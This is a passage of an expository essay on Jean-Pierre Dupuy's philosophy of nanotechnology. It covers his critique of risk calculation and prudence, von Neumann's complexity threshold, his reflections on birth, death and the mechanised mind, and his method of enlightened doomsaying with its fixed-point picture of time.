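# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on Nanoethics and Enlightened Doomsaying

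## What was Dupuy responding to?

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher who taught at the École Polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford University. According to the author's note in his *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* (2006), he founded the Polytechnique's research centre for cognitive science and epistemology and directed it until 1999. He also wrote a history of cybernetics, a field that took shape in the 1940s and studies control and communication in machines and living things.

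In the 2000s he brought that background to nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In his critical work "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics", published in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* in 2007, Dupuy argues that weighing risks, or adding up costs and benefits, cannot serve as an ethics for technologies that may change the values people would use to do the weighing. His constructive work proposes a method he calls enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*), which treats a catastrophe as a real part of the future so that people act to prevent it. He developed the criticism and the method mostly in different texts, and readers can easily attribute ideas from one to the other.

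### Which text holds which idea

The earliest relevant text is Dupuy's technical paper on equilibrium in the social sciences, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2000. Its central notion is the "projected equilibrium", Dupuy's name for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still comes true after people have heard it and reacted to it. In 2002 he applied this way of thinking to disasters in the book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, which contains the full argument for enlightened doomsaying. An English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, appeared in 2022.

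They did have a short version in "Complexity and Uncertainty", a chapter Dupuy wrote in March 2004 for a workshop on the risks of nanotechnology. It appeared in the European Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004). The last pages name and sketch enlightened doomsaying, and refer to the 2002 book for the technical details.

Later that year, Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, a colleague at the Polytechnique, published *Living with Uncertainty* (2004), which reused long stretches of the chapter almost word for word but dropped the name "enlightened doomsaying". In the chapter, Dupuy had reserved that name for the search for a future that protects against disaster, and had called the search for a future people want "ongoing normative assessment". The joint paper uses the second name for both searches. It ran in the philosophy journal *Techné*, and the editors of the issue, Schummer and Baird, picked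 out a different word from it, "prophecy", in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (2004). In their summary, ordinary forecasters and scenario writers leave out the effect that their own predictions have on what people do, and Dupuy and Grinbaum wanted to include it.

The 2007 article covers all this in one sentence, where Dupuy mentions ongoing normative assessment as one conception of prudence that deserves to count as ethical and cites the *Techné* paper. His reference list does not include the 2002 book. Someone who reads only the article will therefore find the criticism but not the proposed remedy.

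### A promise to transform civilisation

In June 2002 the US National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, issued the document that provoked much of this writing, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a large collection edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. The contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) to merge and bring about a "transformation of civilization". One scenario includes the words "No death". Another passage raises the possibility that "wholly new ethical principles" will govern such matters as brain implants and the place of robots in society, though the contributors added that human identity and dignity must survive. They also had a more practical motive, writing that American prosperity and security rested on technological superiority and that the country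 had to move forward or fall behind.

Dupuy had been puzzled that a list of three technologies ended with a science, cognitive science. A joking four-line verse in the volume suggested to him that the cognitive scientists were there to do the thinking for the others. In the verse, they think of a thing, the nano people build it, the bio people implement it, and the IT people monitor and control it.

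British scientists were less impressed. In 2003 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned an independent study from the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) was a sober report, and a member of the working group presented it in *Physics World* as a dose of common sense amid the scare stories and the hype. It said that a reader could be forgiven for finding many of the American papers "less about sound science and technology than they are about science fiction". It used the plural "nanotechnologies" because the working group could find nothing that the various activities shared except their tiny dimensions. The report described many benefits of the field and called for public debate. It also called for rules to limit exposure to nanoparticles, which it described as one small area of the subject, and for immediate research into their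 effects on health and the environment.

The Brussels workshop had much the same concerns. The European Commission asked seventeen experts about hazards from materials that nanotechnology might yield within three to five years. They agreed unanimously that nobody could predict a nanoparticle's toxicity from the known toxicity of the same substance in bulk, and they found too few data on doses and exposure for a complete risk assessment. Dupuy was one of the seventeen. He could not attend, but he sent the organisers a contribution that set out a theory of time.

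Much of the public argument in 2003 was about whether "molecular manufacturing", building products atom by atom, was possible. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous, thought it was. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied that one cannot simply push atoms together and expect them to react, because a reaction depends on the whole chemical environment. Drexler pointed out that enzymes do precise chemistry all the time, and Smalley answered that they do it only in water. Dupuy called the debate a red herring. He argued that living cells already assemble molecules, so molecular manufacturing is feasible if one is willing to regard a cell as a machine. He was interested instead in how people had come to regard cells that way.

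This put him at odds with the sceptics as well as the enthusiasts. The science writer Philip Ball had argued in 2003 that chemists had been rearranging atoms for two centuries, that nanotechnology had no coherent aims of its own, and that it should not be treated as a source of unprecedented moral problems. Dupuy accepted the point about chemistry and rejected the other two. He claimed that the field is unified by what the philosopher Karl Popper called a metaphysical research programme, meaning the untestable assumptions about the world that guide a science, and that its new ethical problems also come from these assumptions. If the Royal Society was right that only size holds the field together, then each material and use raises its own ethical questions, and a general philosophy of nanotechnology has no subject matter.

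### Von Neumann's threshold

To show that there is such a programme, Dupuy and Grinbaum turn to intellectual history. The usual story begins in 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman told an audience that nothing in physics forbids arranging matter atom by atom. In his picture, the chemist decides where each atom should go and the physicist puts it there. Dupuy and Grinbaum start instead with a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann at the California Institute of Technology on the theory of automata, including automata that reproduce themselves. They find in it a picture of self-organisation, in which order arises from the interaction of a system's parts without a designer placing each one.

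According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, von Neumann began from a result of the cyberneticians Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They had found that a network of idealised neurons can compute any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this remarkable, and then asked how much it covered. We can describe the ability to recognise a triangle whatever its size or position, but the general ability to see that one thing looks like another is harder to describe. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of that general ability might be a description of the structure that produces it. In that case, we learn nothing from being told that some network has the ability, because we can specify the ability only by describing the network.

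Von Neumann then conjectured that complexity has a threshold, below which organisation can only run down and above which complexity can grow. He supposed that at this same threshold a structure becomes simpler than any description of what it can do. Chess is a rough example, since its rules fit on a page but no library could hold a list of the games they allow. Anyone who built an automaton above the threshold would be as helpless before it as we now are before complex natural phenomena.

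Dupuy restates the idea in more recent terms in the European Commission chapter. He argues that the simplest model of a complex process is the process itself, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Even perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, he adds, would not be enough to predict the outcome. This seems too strong, at least for automata that follow fixed rules. Somebody who knew the rules and the starting state could run a second copy and watch, though they could not find a shortcut. Testing would still be seriously difficult in practice, because a copy in a sealed laboratory is not exposed to everything the original will encounter outside, but engineers have some experience with testing problems.

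### Loss of control by design

Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude from von Neumann's conjecture that the engineers of the future will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. Engineers have traditionally started with a function and devised a structure to perform it. They argue that an engineer who wants to make something like life cannot work this way, because one of life's essential properties is its capacity to become more complex. A device that did only what its maker had specified would lack that property, and so would count as a failure.

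Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore revise the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell and cannot stop it. Where the apprentice made a mistake, they predict that future nanotechnologists will set out to start processes they do not control, and so will lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but by design. This idea draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that scientists had gone from observing nature to acting into it, starting processes whose outcome nobody can foresee or reverse. She quoted the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's remark that basic research is what he is doing when he doesn't know what he is doing.

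The conclusion is worth taking seriously, but it needs a premise that von Neumann's conjecture does not supply. People can control a thing without being able to list everything it might do. Brewers controlled yeast for thousands of years without any description of what a yeast cell can do, because they needed to know only that it would stay within certain bounds.

Dupuy's own examples also fit poorly with the idea that engineers are giving up control and hoping for surprises. In late 2003 an Israeli team made transistors from carbon nanotubes, using strands of DNA to position the tubes. That December IBM made memory chips using a plastic polymer that arranges itself into a pattern, and researchers at DuPont and two American universities used DNA to sort nanotubes by diameter and electronic properties. In all of these cases the engineers chose self-assembly because it is dependable. One of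 the Israeli scientists praised the DNA for determining where the nanotubes sit. The examples do involve people using the self-organising powers of living material, which is part of what Dupuy wanted to show.

The claim that survives is conditional. If engineers set out to build systems that grow more complex by themselves, unpredictability is part of the aim, and better engineering will not remove it. Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that the time for self-replicating machinery had not come and might never come. They also concede that most of what nanotechnology had produced by 2004 was new materials, and that the problems with those materials concerned toxicity, which had worried the Royal Society and the experts in Brussels.

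They answer their own concession by arguing that the metaphysical ideas driving a technology have effects too, and can raise ethical problems whether or not anyone ever builds it. They are mainly interested in these effects. They quote a 2004 European report, which said that the vision of converging technologies would prove productive even if little of it came about. (Dupuy sat on the expert group behind the report.) The reply has some merit, since visions do attract money and careers. But it concerns what people believe about machines rather than what machines may do, so it cannot by itself establish that a physical process will get out of hand.

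### The standard tools for an uncertain future

Dupuy and Grinbaum also criticized the theory that economists and governments used to decide what to do about such prospects. That theory rests on a few ideas from ethics and decision theory.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences for everyone concerned. Because nobody knows the consequences for certain, the usual consequentialist method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each value multiplied by the outcome's probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each possible state of the world *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* in that state.

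Dupuy seems to have been undecided about consequentialism in 2004. In the European Commission chapter, he writes that we must choose it over any other moral doctrine when the stakes are high, but that we cannot foresee the consequences it requires us to weigh. In the corresponding passage of the *Techné* paper, he and Grinbaum say instead that no available ethical theory, including consequentialism, is up to the challenge.

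The formula needs probabilities, and in 1921 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that we do not always have them. He used *risk* for cases where observed frequencies give us objective probabilities, as they do for house fires, and *uncertainty* for cases where we have no such probabilities. John Maynard Keynes independently made a similar distinction the same year. On this view, nobody can apply the formula to decisions made under uncertainty.

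In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory in which a probability expresses an agent's own degree of belief and need not correspond to any regularity in nature. One can infer these subjective probabilities from the agent's choices, provided the choices are coherent. Knight's distinction then loses its practical importance, because an agent who doesn't know a probability can always assign probabilities to its possible values and calculate expected utility. Suppose nobody knows how often a new coating harms its users, and a regulator thinks rates of 1 per cent and 3 per cent equally likely. The regulator should then assign an individual user a 2 per cent chance of harm, exactly as if that figure had come from a long series of trials.

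People do not always choose as Savage's theory requires. Dupuy and Grinbaum describe the best-known case, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black. A second holds twenty balls, red and black in unknown proportions. You pick an urn, name a colour, and win if a ball drawn at random has that colour. The first urn gives you an even chance. By Savage's reasoning, you have no reason to prefer it. If you suspect that the second urn contains more of one colour, you can bet on that colour with a better than even chance, and if you have no suspicion either way, the two urns are equally good. Yet many people firmly prefer the first urn, and Ellsberg found the same preference among a group of leading economists. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this an aversion to not knowing. A follower of Savage can answer that the economists made a mistake, since people's actual choices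 do not refute a theory of how they ought to choose.

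## What mistakes does Dupuy find in the ethics of nanotechnology?

Dupuy opened the 2007 article with a joke about a joke club whose members know each other's jokes so well that they call them out by number. He thought nanoethics had reached this stage while still very young, with people trading the same arguments and replies. He blamed three mistakes about what ethics is and what it should examine. He then turned to questions about death, birth, nature and the mind that he thought these mistakes had crowded out.

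### Prudence passed off as ethics

Dupuy complains that most writers on nanoethics (ninety per cent of those he had read, by his estimate) confuse ethics with prudence, in the sense of rational risk management. He explains the difference with Kant's example of two honest shopkeepers. One is honest because he thinks it his duty, the other because he fears losing customers if they catch him cheating. An observer could not tell them apart, but only the first acts morally.

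A company developing nanotechnology may resemble the frightened shopkeeper. It has to invest a great deal over many years, so even if it cares only about its own interests, it needs to know what harm its products might do and how the public will react. Dupuy grants that it would be irrational not to find out, but he objects to calling this ethics. He also sees a practical danger in assessing the risks this way. For any country today, he writes, the foremost risk is falling behind in the scientific, economic and military race, and once this is counted as a risk, critics of the technology have no chance of winning the argument.

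Dupuy criticizes the economist's calculation of risks, and he regards the precautionary principle as merely its latest form. He accepts that some kinds of prudence are ethical, such as Aristotle's practical wisdom. He doesn't offer Kant's ethics of duty as the alternative, because he thinks it inadequate to the deepest questions nanotechnology raises.

The complaint works well against firms and governments that assess risks to themselves, but less well against the Royal Society, which wanted to limit people's exposure to nanoparticles. A regulator who protects strangers from lung disease because she cares about their health acts much like the dutiful shopkeeper, so Dupuy needs a different argument against her.

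### When the yardstick changes

One mistake Dupuy finds is ignoring the limits of cost-benefit analysis. Some assessors look beyond health and safety to human values, but then count those values as further costs and benefits. Dupuy says that we can speak of risk only if there is a possible harm that counts as bad, we can assign it some likelihood, and we have a way to measure it, such as the preferences of the people affected.

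A possible outcome is called a risk only if it is bad. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) gives the example of a tourist who speaks of the "risk" of rain and a farmer in a drought who speaks of the "chance" of it. *Nanotech, Contingency, Finitude*, a preprint on technological uncertainty, makes the related point that talking about risk is a way of deciding which uncertainties deserve investigation.

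Dupuy applies his conditions to the "transformation of civilization" that the American report of 2002 promised. He doubts that anyone can say whether this transformation would be good or bad, or how likely it is. No one can evaluate it by adding up gains and losses across the population either, because it may change what people regard as a gain.

His main example is *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report on human genetic engineering by a US presidential commission. The commissioners observed that many of our values depend on thinking of a person as having a fairly stable character, and that this idea might become outmoded if people could use gene splicing to make basic changes in themselves over a lifetime. They thought people were unlikely to have clear responses to so profound a change in advance. Dupuy thinks the commissioners found the decisive difficulty but failed to recognize it, because they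 described it as uncertainty, which is ignorance of a fact. He argues that this is a case of indeterminacy, in which there is no fact yet to be known, and that our own technological choices will partly cause the change in our values.

Dupuy appeals to Popper and to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, but neither fully supports his argument. He credits Popper with proving that we cannot anticipate our future values. Popper's well-known argument is that we cannot predict future knowledge, because if we could predict tomorrow's discoveries, we would have made them today. That shows a limit on prediction, but there could still be a fact to predict. Dupuy also points out that Heisenberg's "uncertainty principle" is really an indeterminacy principle. But quantum theory gives exact probabilities for outcomes that are, on the usual reading, indeterminate, so indeterminacy alone cannot rule out probabilities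 for future values.

Dupuy challenges Bayesians, whose school includes Savage's theory of subjective probability, to assign probabilities to possible value systems. They could make a start, since it isn't absurd to think it 70 per cent likely that our grandchildren will care less about privacy than we do. But they would also have to allow for value systems that nobody has thought of yet, and they would need a common scale for comparing the satisfactions of different systems. These are serious problems, but we can assume for the sake of argument that somebody solves them.

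A country might have to decide whether to permit a brain implant. People today score life with the implant at 4 and life without it at 6. People who grow up with the implant will score the same two lives at 9 and 3, while people who grow up without it will keep today's scores. The country's citizens will therefore be glad of whichever choice it makes. Nobody is uncertain about anything, but the formula for expected utility can't be applied until somebody decides whose scores to use. Dupuy is therefore right that better information would not remove the difficulty. He seems to be wrong about the reason, because nothing in the example is indeterminate except the choice itself.

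A Bayesian can reply that the country should use the scores of the people who are choosing, at the time they choose. On that view, it should forbid the implant unless its citizens also care about satisfying their descendants on the descendants' own terms. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, defends judging from the present for different reasons. He argues that our historical situation is not the best possible place to judge from, but it is all we have. He also sees that people who evaluate the future from the present can easily become paternalistic, telling later generations what is good for them. He would rather ask why we should accept a particular technological promise now.

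The best reply to Dupuy is to judge by present values, but this concedes that cost-benefit analysis cannot be the whole of ethics. Choosing to use present values is a moral decision, and it cannot be made by cost-benefit analysis, which needs a standard of value before it can start. The analysis can still be useful where values are unlikely to change. For example, nobody expects nanotechnology to change people's view that lung disease is bad.

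Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, agrees with Dupuy that risk analysis has little to offer on the future of nanotechnology, but he is more hopeful about what can replace it. He uses "great uncertainty" for cases where we don't know the probabilities and may also not know our options, their possible consequences, or how to value those consequences. On this view, the problem Dupuy raises about values is another kind of uncertainty, and people can still reason about it.

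Much of the debate consists of what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments, which have the form "A can lead to B, B is bad, so we should not do A". Some are good. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent such arguments against almost anything, since almost any action could eventually provoke a war. Hansson therefore checks whether an opposite effect is just as plausible. An implant that could control someone's behaviour could also help a disabled person regain control of her body. He also asks whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. People worry about a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who don't, but any useful new technology could produce such a divide.

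Dupuy's warning about values looks weak because values would also change without nanotechnology. In a passage Dupuy quotes, the commissioners noted that mass education, indoctrination and new institutions also change what people want and value. People in a country that bans the implant will still change their minds about many things. Dupuy could answer that he is showing a limit of calculation, not predicting a harm, and that these other cases only strengthen his point. But that limit would then apply to railways and schools too, and people have managed to make reasonable decisions about those.

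### The dreams of reason

Dupuy also criticizes ethicists for examining techniques instead of technologies. He uses "technique" to mean know-how, such as how to split uranium nuclei, and "technology" to mean the discourse that connects this know-how with other techniques, with institutions and rules, and with the images people have of it. He believes, for instance, that nuclear power can operate only under officials who are willing to hide things and lie. That claim is open to dispute, but it is about institutions, so studying the physics could not settle it.

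Dupuy is most interested in the images. Arendt began *The Human Condition* with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which a journalist had welcomed as a first step toward escaping "men's imprisonment to the earth". Christians had called the earth a vale of tears, but Arendt thought nobody before had regarded it as a prison for human bodies. A respectable newspaper was now printing an idea that had previously appeared only in science fiction.

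Dupuy concludes that such dreams lead scientists to develop techniques, and that they change the human condition whether or not the techniques work. He calls them "dreams of reason", after a Goya engraving whose Spanish title can mean either "the sleep of reason produces monsters" or "the dream of reason produces monsters". Most of the converging technologies did not yet exist, but ethicists could already study the dreams. Dupuy counts metaphysics, ideology and popular novels among them, whether or not scientists take them seriously.

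One of the Israeli scientists who made transistors with DNA said that the team had brought biology "to self-assemble an electronic device". Self-assembly normally means that a thing assembles itself, but here the scientists get biology to assemble something for them. Dupuy takes the wording as a sign of an ambition to harness living things for human ends, though a remark to a newspaper is thin evidence for so large an ambition. His case that dreams are causes is also weaker than he suggests, since he mostly shows that the dreams came first. Arendt wrote about the wish to make life artificial a year before Feynman's lecture, but that does not establish whether the wish influenced anyone in a laboratory.

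Nordmann thought ethicists were already giving dreams too much attention. He described an "if and then" pattern, in which a writer begins with something possible ("if we could ever stop ageing") and ends by demanding action now, as though the technology were on its way. In one of his cases, notes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces said that immobilised patients could communicate at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and suggested that at this rate they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling words by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts. He considered ethical concern a scarce resource and wanted ethicists to direct it to things that already existed, such as electrodes deep in the brain that relieve tremors but can also alter a patient's mood.

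In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom urged people to consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within fifty years, and Nordmann dismissed the idea as incredible. Twenty years later it no longer looks incredible, and ethicists who followed Nordmann's advice would have started work on it late.

Dupuy and Nordmann are closer than all this suggests. Dupuy's question about immortality concerns the present. He asks what the wish to live forever does to those who have it now, and declines to discuss whether it could come true. Nordmann endorses Dupuy's attack on the idea that the self is an algorithm, and suggests questioning the visions behind current research, such as the picture of a cell as a factory whose machinery needs repair. They differ over which dreams to study. Dupuy would consider any of them, while Nordmann asks whether a vision underlies funded research, which at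 least gives the ethicist a way to choose.

Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, look back on the dispute for lessons about quantum technology. They share Nordmann's worry about a "speculation trap", but accept that the ethics of a technology at such an early stage requires some speculation. They recommend "vision assessment", which means asking who is putting forward an image of the future, what they assume and whom they leave out. This would improve on Dupuy, who writes that "men dream science before doing it" but says little about who these men are.

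Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who studies technology assessment, thinks speculation has a place in exploratory philosophy but should not count as applied ethics. Most of the rest of Dupuy's article is exploratory philosophy in this sense.

### The given and the made

*Splicing Life* asked whether gene splicing could change human nature, but could not answer because nobody agrees on what human nature is. Dupuy says people in a secular society will never agree, since the question makes sense only in theology. He follows Arendt, who wrote that if we have a nature, only a god could know it. Jean-Paul Sartre concluded that there is no human nature and that people are whatever they make of themselves. Dupuy thinks this view doesn't help anyone looking for limits, and that it leads directly to Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist who promotes living forever.

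Dupuy prefers to ask about the human condition, Arendt's term for the circumstances that shape human life. These include things people are given, like birth and death, and things they make, like cities and laws. He thinks the balance between the two is fragile, and that the dream behind nanotechnology is to replace everything given with something made.

Kurzweil calls disease and death "problems to be overcome". Dupuy says that people have always dreamed of immortality but have only recently regarded death as a problem that technology can solve. He contrasts Kurzweil with Ivan Illich, a social critic he once worked with, who wrote that "we will certainly die" and that the pursuit of health can itself become a sickness. Dupuy argues that traditional cultures helped people make sense of pain and death, and that we cannot make sense of something we seek only to get rid of. The second claim is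 doubtful, because a family can find meaning in a relative's death from cancer while hoping that researchers will cure the disease. Dupuy admits that some will find Illich reactionary, and says that ethics exists mainly to raise uncomfortable questions, not to tell us what is good and bad.

The revolt against birth is harder to notice. In 1956 Günther Anders, a philosopher and Arendt's first husband, described a "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at having been born instead of made. Dupuy believes that the converging technologies confirm Anders's idea. Their promoters want humans to take over evolution and improve on its clumsy work, which includes humans themselves. As the engineers become more ambitious, they make themselves look more obsolete.

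Dupuy's distinction creates a difficulty. If people living under different conditions would be no less human, as he says, it is unclear why they should not try to do without death. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, complains that Dupuy treats today's human condition as the only conceivable frame of reference. He suggests a simpler argument: Dupuy could describe the paradise that nanotechnology promises and ask people whether they find it so enticing. This would openly appeal to present values. But if Dupuy may judge by present values, so may the cost-benefit analysts, and his argument about the changing yardstick loses much of its force against them.

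### A mind that mechanises itself

Dupuy argues that the converging technologies share the metaphysical research programme of cognitive science, which sets out to return the mind to the natural world. It tries to do this by treating the mind as an algorithm, a set of fixed rules for processing information. Biologists then described life the same way, and eventually some people described the laws of physics as computations too. Dupuy compares this to an act by the Swiss clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and tried to move the piano. The mind looks closer to nature because people have redescribed nature as something a mind might have designed.

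Dupuy finds a paradox in the mechanisation of the mind. The mind that does the mechanising gains enormous power, since it can hope to reshape and even manufacture minds, while the mind it mechanises becomes one more machine. Dupuy says that these two minds are distinct but closely related, like the two ends of a seesaw, though they appear to be one. He asks in whose name people will exercise their new power over themselves if they regard themselves as machines and meaning as mere appearance.

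The paradox depends on that last clause. A calculator is a mechanism, yet it gets the sum right. Someone who thinks minds are mechanisms can likewise hold that some of them respond to good reasons. Dupuy's objection succeeds only against people who believe mechanism makes meaning an illusion, and he does not show that everyone in cognitive science believes this.

Promoters of nanotechnology often imagine that their critics accuse them of "playing God". Dupuy rejects the accusation because he reads the Bible as presenting humans as co-creators of the world. He thinks that religion and science have together removed every external source of moral limits, but that a free society still needs to limit itself. Rousseau wanted people to obey their own laws as if these were as external to them as the laws of nature. If people come to see nature as something they can remake at will, Dupuy says, the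 comparison no longer helps, and they have fewer moral resources even as their responsibilities grow.

### The golem's advice

Dupuy ends with two stories. In one, a man in Vienna in 1945 went to see the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. The man's wife had died soon after they were reunited after the concentration camps. Frankl asked whether the man would want him to create a woman exactly like her, with all her memories, if God gave him the power. The man said no, and started a new life. Dupuy takes this to show that when we love someone, we do not love a list of characteristics, and he fears that people who want to remake the world see only such lists.

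The other story is a thirteenth-century tale that Dupuy heard from the biophysicist Henri Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah succeeds in making an artificial man, a golem, which proves that he has understood how God created the world. The golem points out that people who meet a stranger in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made him. Jeremiah, who hadn't thought of that, asks what to do, and the golem tells him to unmake it. Jeremiah does so and concludes that we should seek the knowledge needed to create a man but abstain from using it.

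The lesson is hard to follow because, in the tale as in the principle Dupuy takes from the philosopher Giambattista Vico, we truly know only what we can make. Jeremiah could not have been sure of his knowledge without making the golem, so he had to act first and abstain afterwards. This ended safely because the golem was obliging and Jeremiah could undo it. People who build something that spreads by itself may not be able to undo it.

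Dupuy also does not say when to abstain. The tale suggests possible rules, such as not making things that people cannot tell apart from humans, or things we cannot unmake, but he states neither. He says only that the friends who told him the stories never wanted to halt research, and that we should think through what we are doing.

A committee would get more help from the five-step procedure in Hansson's *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011). The committee first collects possibilities that point in different directions, has scientists check them, and applies symmetry tests. It then gives more weight to effects that are novel, that have no limit in space or time, or that disturb complex systems. Finally, it looks for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect. Dupuy's argument about values applies to this last step, because the people looking back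 may have values that the decision itself gave them.

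## How is enlightened doomsaying supposed to work?

In his own method, Dupuy also asks people to look back on the present from the future. He wants them to take a coming disaster seriously while they can still prevent it, rather than to defend a decision afterwards. He thinks they often have enough information to act but do not believe it.

### Knowing without believing

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave or irreversible harm. France adopted a version in a 1995 law, which requires "effective and proportionate" measures at an "economically acceptable cost". Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone can make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size, or work out the cost of preventing that damage.

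They also point out that people can apply the principle only when they know that they are uncertain. In the European Commission chapter, Dupuy compares being unaware of one's uncertainty to the blind spot in the eye, where we see nothing and do not notice that we see nothing. He doubts that more research will always resolve the uncertainty, since it sometimes uncovers complications that leave officials less sure. All this may be true and still be a weak objection to the principle. A rule against using doubt as an excuse for delay is still useful when people do have doubts, as they did about nanoparticles.

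Dupuy and Grinbaum also object that uncertainty is not the main obstacle. They write that before anyone had heard of precaution, governments did not act on what they knew until catastrophe struck. The two conclude that a person can know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. They cite the English researcher David Fleming, who argued from many examples that a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

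In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy later applied this idea to climate change, which scientists had been warning about for more than a quarter of a century. Their forecasts for the end of this century ranged from two to six degrees of warming, but half of that uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions. Dupuy thought it absurd to suggest that people fail to act because they don't know how they will react. He also recalled Primo Levi, who used a German saying, that what is morally impossible cannot be real, to try to explain why many European Jews could not believe in the extermination camps even on the platform at Auschwitz.

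Dupuy's claim that people can know a thing without believing it sounds like a contradiction, since philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires belief. It is easier to accept if "believing" means taking a fact seriously enough to change one's plans. But governments may also have more ordinary reasons for waiting. A minister who fully believes that the sea will flood a town in thirty years may still leave the dyke to her successors, because she would have to pay for it and they would get the credit. A new picture of the future would not change that incentive. Dupuy and Grinbaum also admit that some people do see a catastrophe coming and adjust.

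### Tipping points and moral luck

Dupuy and Grinbaum also distrust calculation because many complex systems have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they change abruptly into something different. Far from the threshold, people can mistreat the system without serious consequences, so a cost-benefit analysis produces no surprises. Close to it, Dupuy and Grinbaum say, the analysis becomes meaningless, and people must stay out of the danger zone no matter what. Dupuy adds in the chapter that the warning comes only when it is too late, and that in most cases we do not know where the tipping points are.

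These claims do not fit together very well. Walkers in fog can keep away from a cliff only if they have some idea of where the edge might be. Anyone who says "no further than this" has made a rough estimate of the threshold, and a follower of Savage can calculate with rough estimates. Tipping points are still a good reason to leave a wide margin and to put little trust in a long record of nothing going wrong.

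Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue that people judge moral choices differently from bets. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are white, you should bet on black, and you were right to do so even if a white ball comes out. But suppose a man drives home from a party knowing that he has drunk too much, brakes late at a red light and skids past the pedestrian crossing. We judge him much more harshly if he kills a child on the crossing than if it is empty, although he made the same decision in both cases. Philosophers call this moral luck. In the chapter, Dupuy borrows another case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, about a painter called Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams argues that only the painter's later success could justify him.

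Dupuy thinks humanity is in Gauguin's position. It has chosen to develop its powers without knowing whether this will lead to catastrophe, and only later generations will be able to judge the choice.

Many people would reply that both drunk drivers were equally reckless and one was unlucky. Even if Dupuy is right about the judgement, it comes too late to guide anyone. A man deciding whether to drive home drunk does not know how he will later be judged, and his best reason to call a taxi is that he might well hit someone. Moral luck is therefore no substitute for thinking about probabilities.

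Dupuy draws the more modest lesson that we can know in advance that the verdict will depend on how things turn out. He connects this with the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that the consequences of modern technology are so large that we have a duty to foresee them, but so complex that we cannot. Jonas believed that ethics needs metaphysics, and he advised people to imagine themselves in the future and judge the present from there. Dupuy concluded that doing this would require a different picture of time.

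### Two pictures of time

Dupuy uses "occurring time" to mean the ordinary picture of time, in which the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree. In occurring time, someone who warns of a flood is describing what will happen unless people act, which is not strictly a prediction. If they do act, it will always be true that the flood could have happened. Dupuy thinks this picture does harm because people regard a disaster on one branch among many as unreal, and so do not fear it.

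In projected time, the future is fixed and has no branches. Time forms a loop because people anticipate the future and their reactions cause it. Anything that is not going to happen is impossible, so it makes no sense to speak of preventing it. Dupuy mentions the old story of a judge who kills people because they are fated to commit crimes. The crimes then never take place, so they were not fated, and the judge cannot appeal to fate to justify the killings.

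Dupuy finds a better model in Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah. Tired of warnings that nobody heeds, Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for them because they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false". In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Corry Shores (2022) uses the case of Jonah to explain what Dupuy wants to improve on. Jonah announced the fall of Nineveh, but the people repented and God spared the city, which made Jonah a false prophet. Dupuy is looking for a picture of time in which a prophecy like Jonah's can help avert the disaster and still be true.

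Dupuy says that we already live in projected time every day, when experts forecast tomorrow's traffic, next year's inflation or the result of an election. They present these outcomes as settled, though everyone knows that the public will bring them about. Traffic is an awkward example, because he also uses it in the same chapter to illustrate occurring time. Radio stations warn of jams so that drivers will take another road, and they are pleased if the jam never forms. The forecast alone doesn't determine which picture of time listeners should adopt.

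### Finding the fixed point

A forecaster in projected time has to look for a fixed point, a forecast that still comes true after the public reacts to it. This is hard for a prophet of doom, because if the prophecy frightens people into preventing the catastrophe, the future contains no catastrophe that could have frightened them.

Dupuy solves this in the chapter by leaving a flaw in the loop. People should form an image of the future bad enough and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small probability, *e*. Fear of the catastrophe then prevents it with probability 1 − *e*, and can do so only because *e* is not zero.

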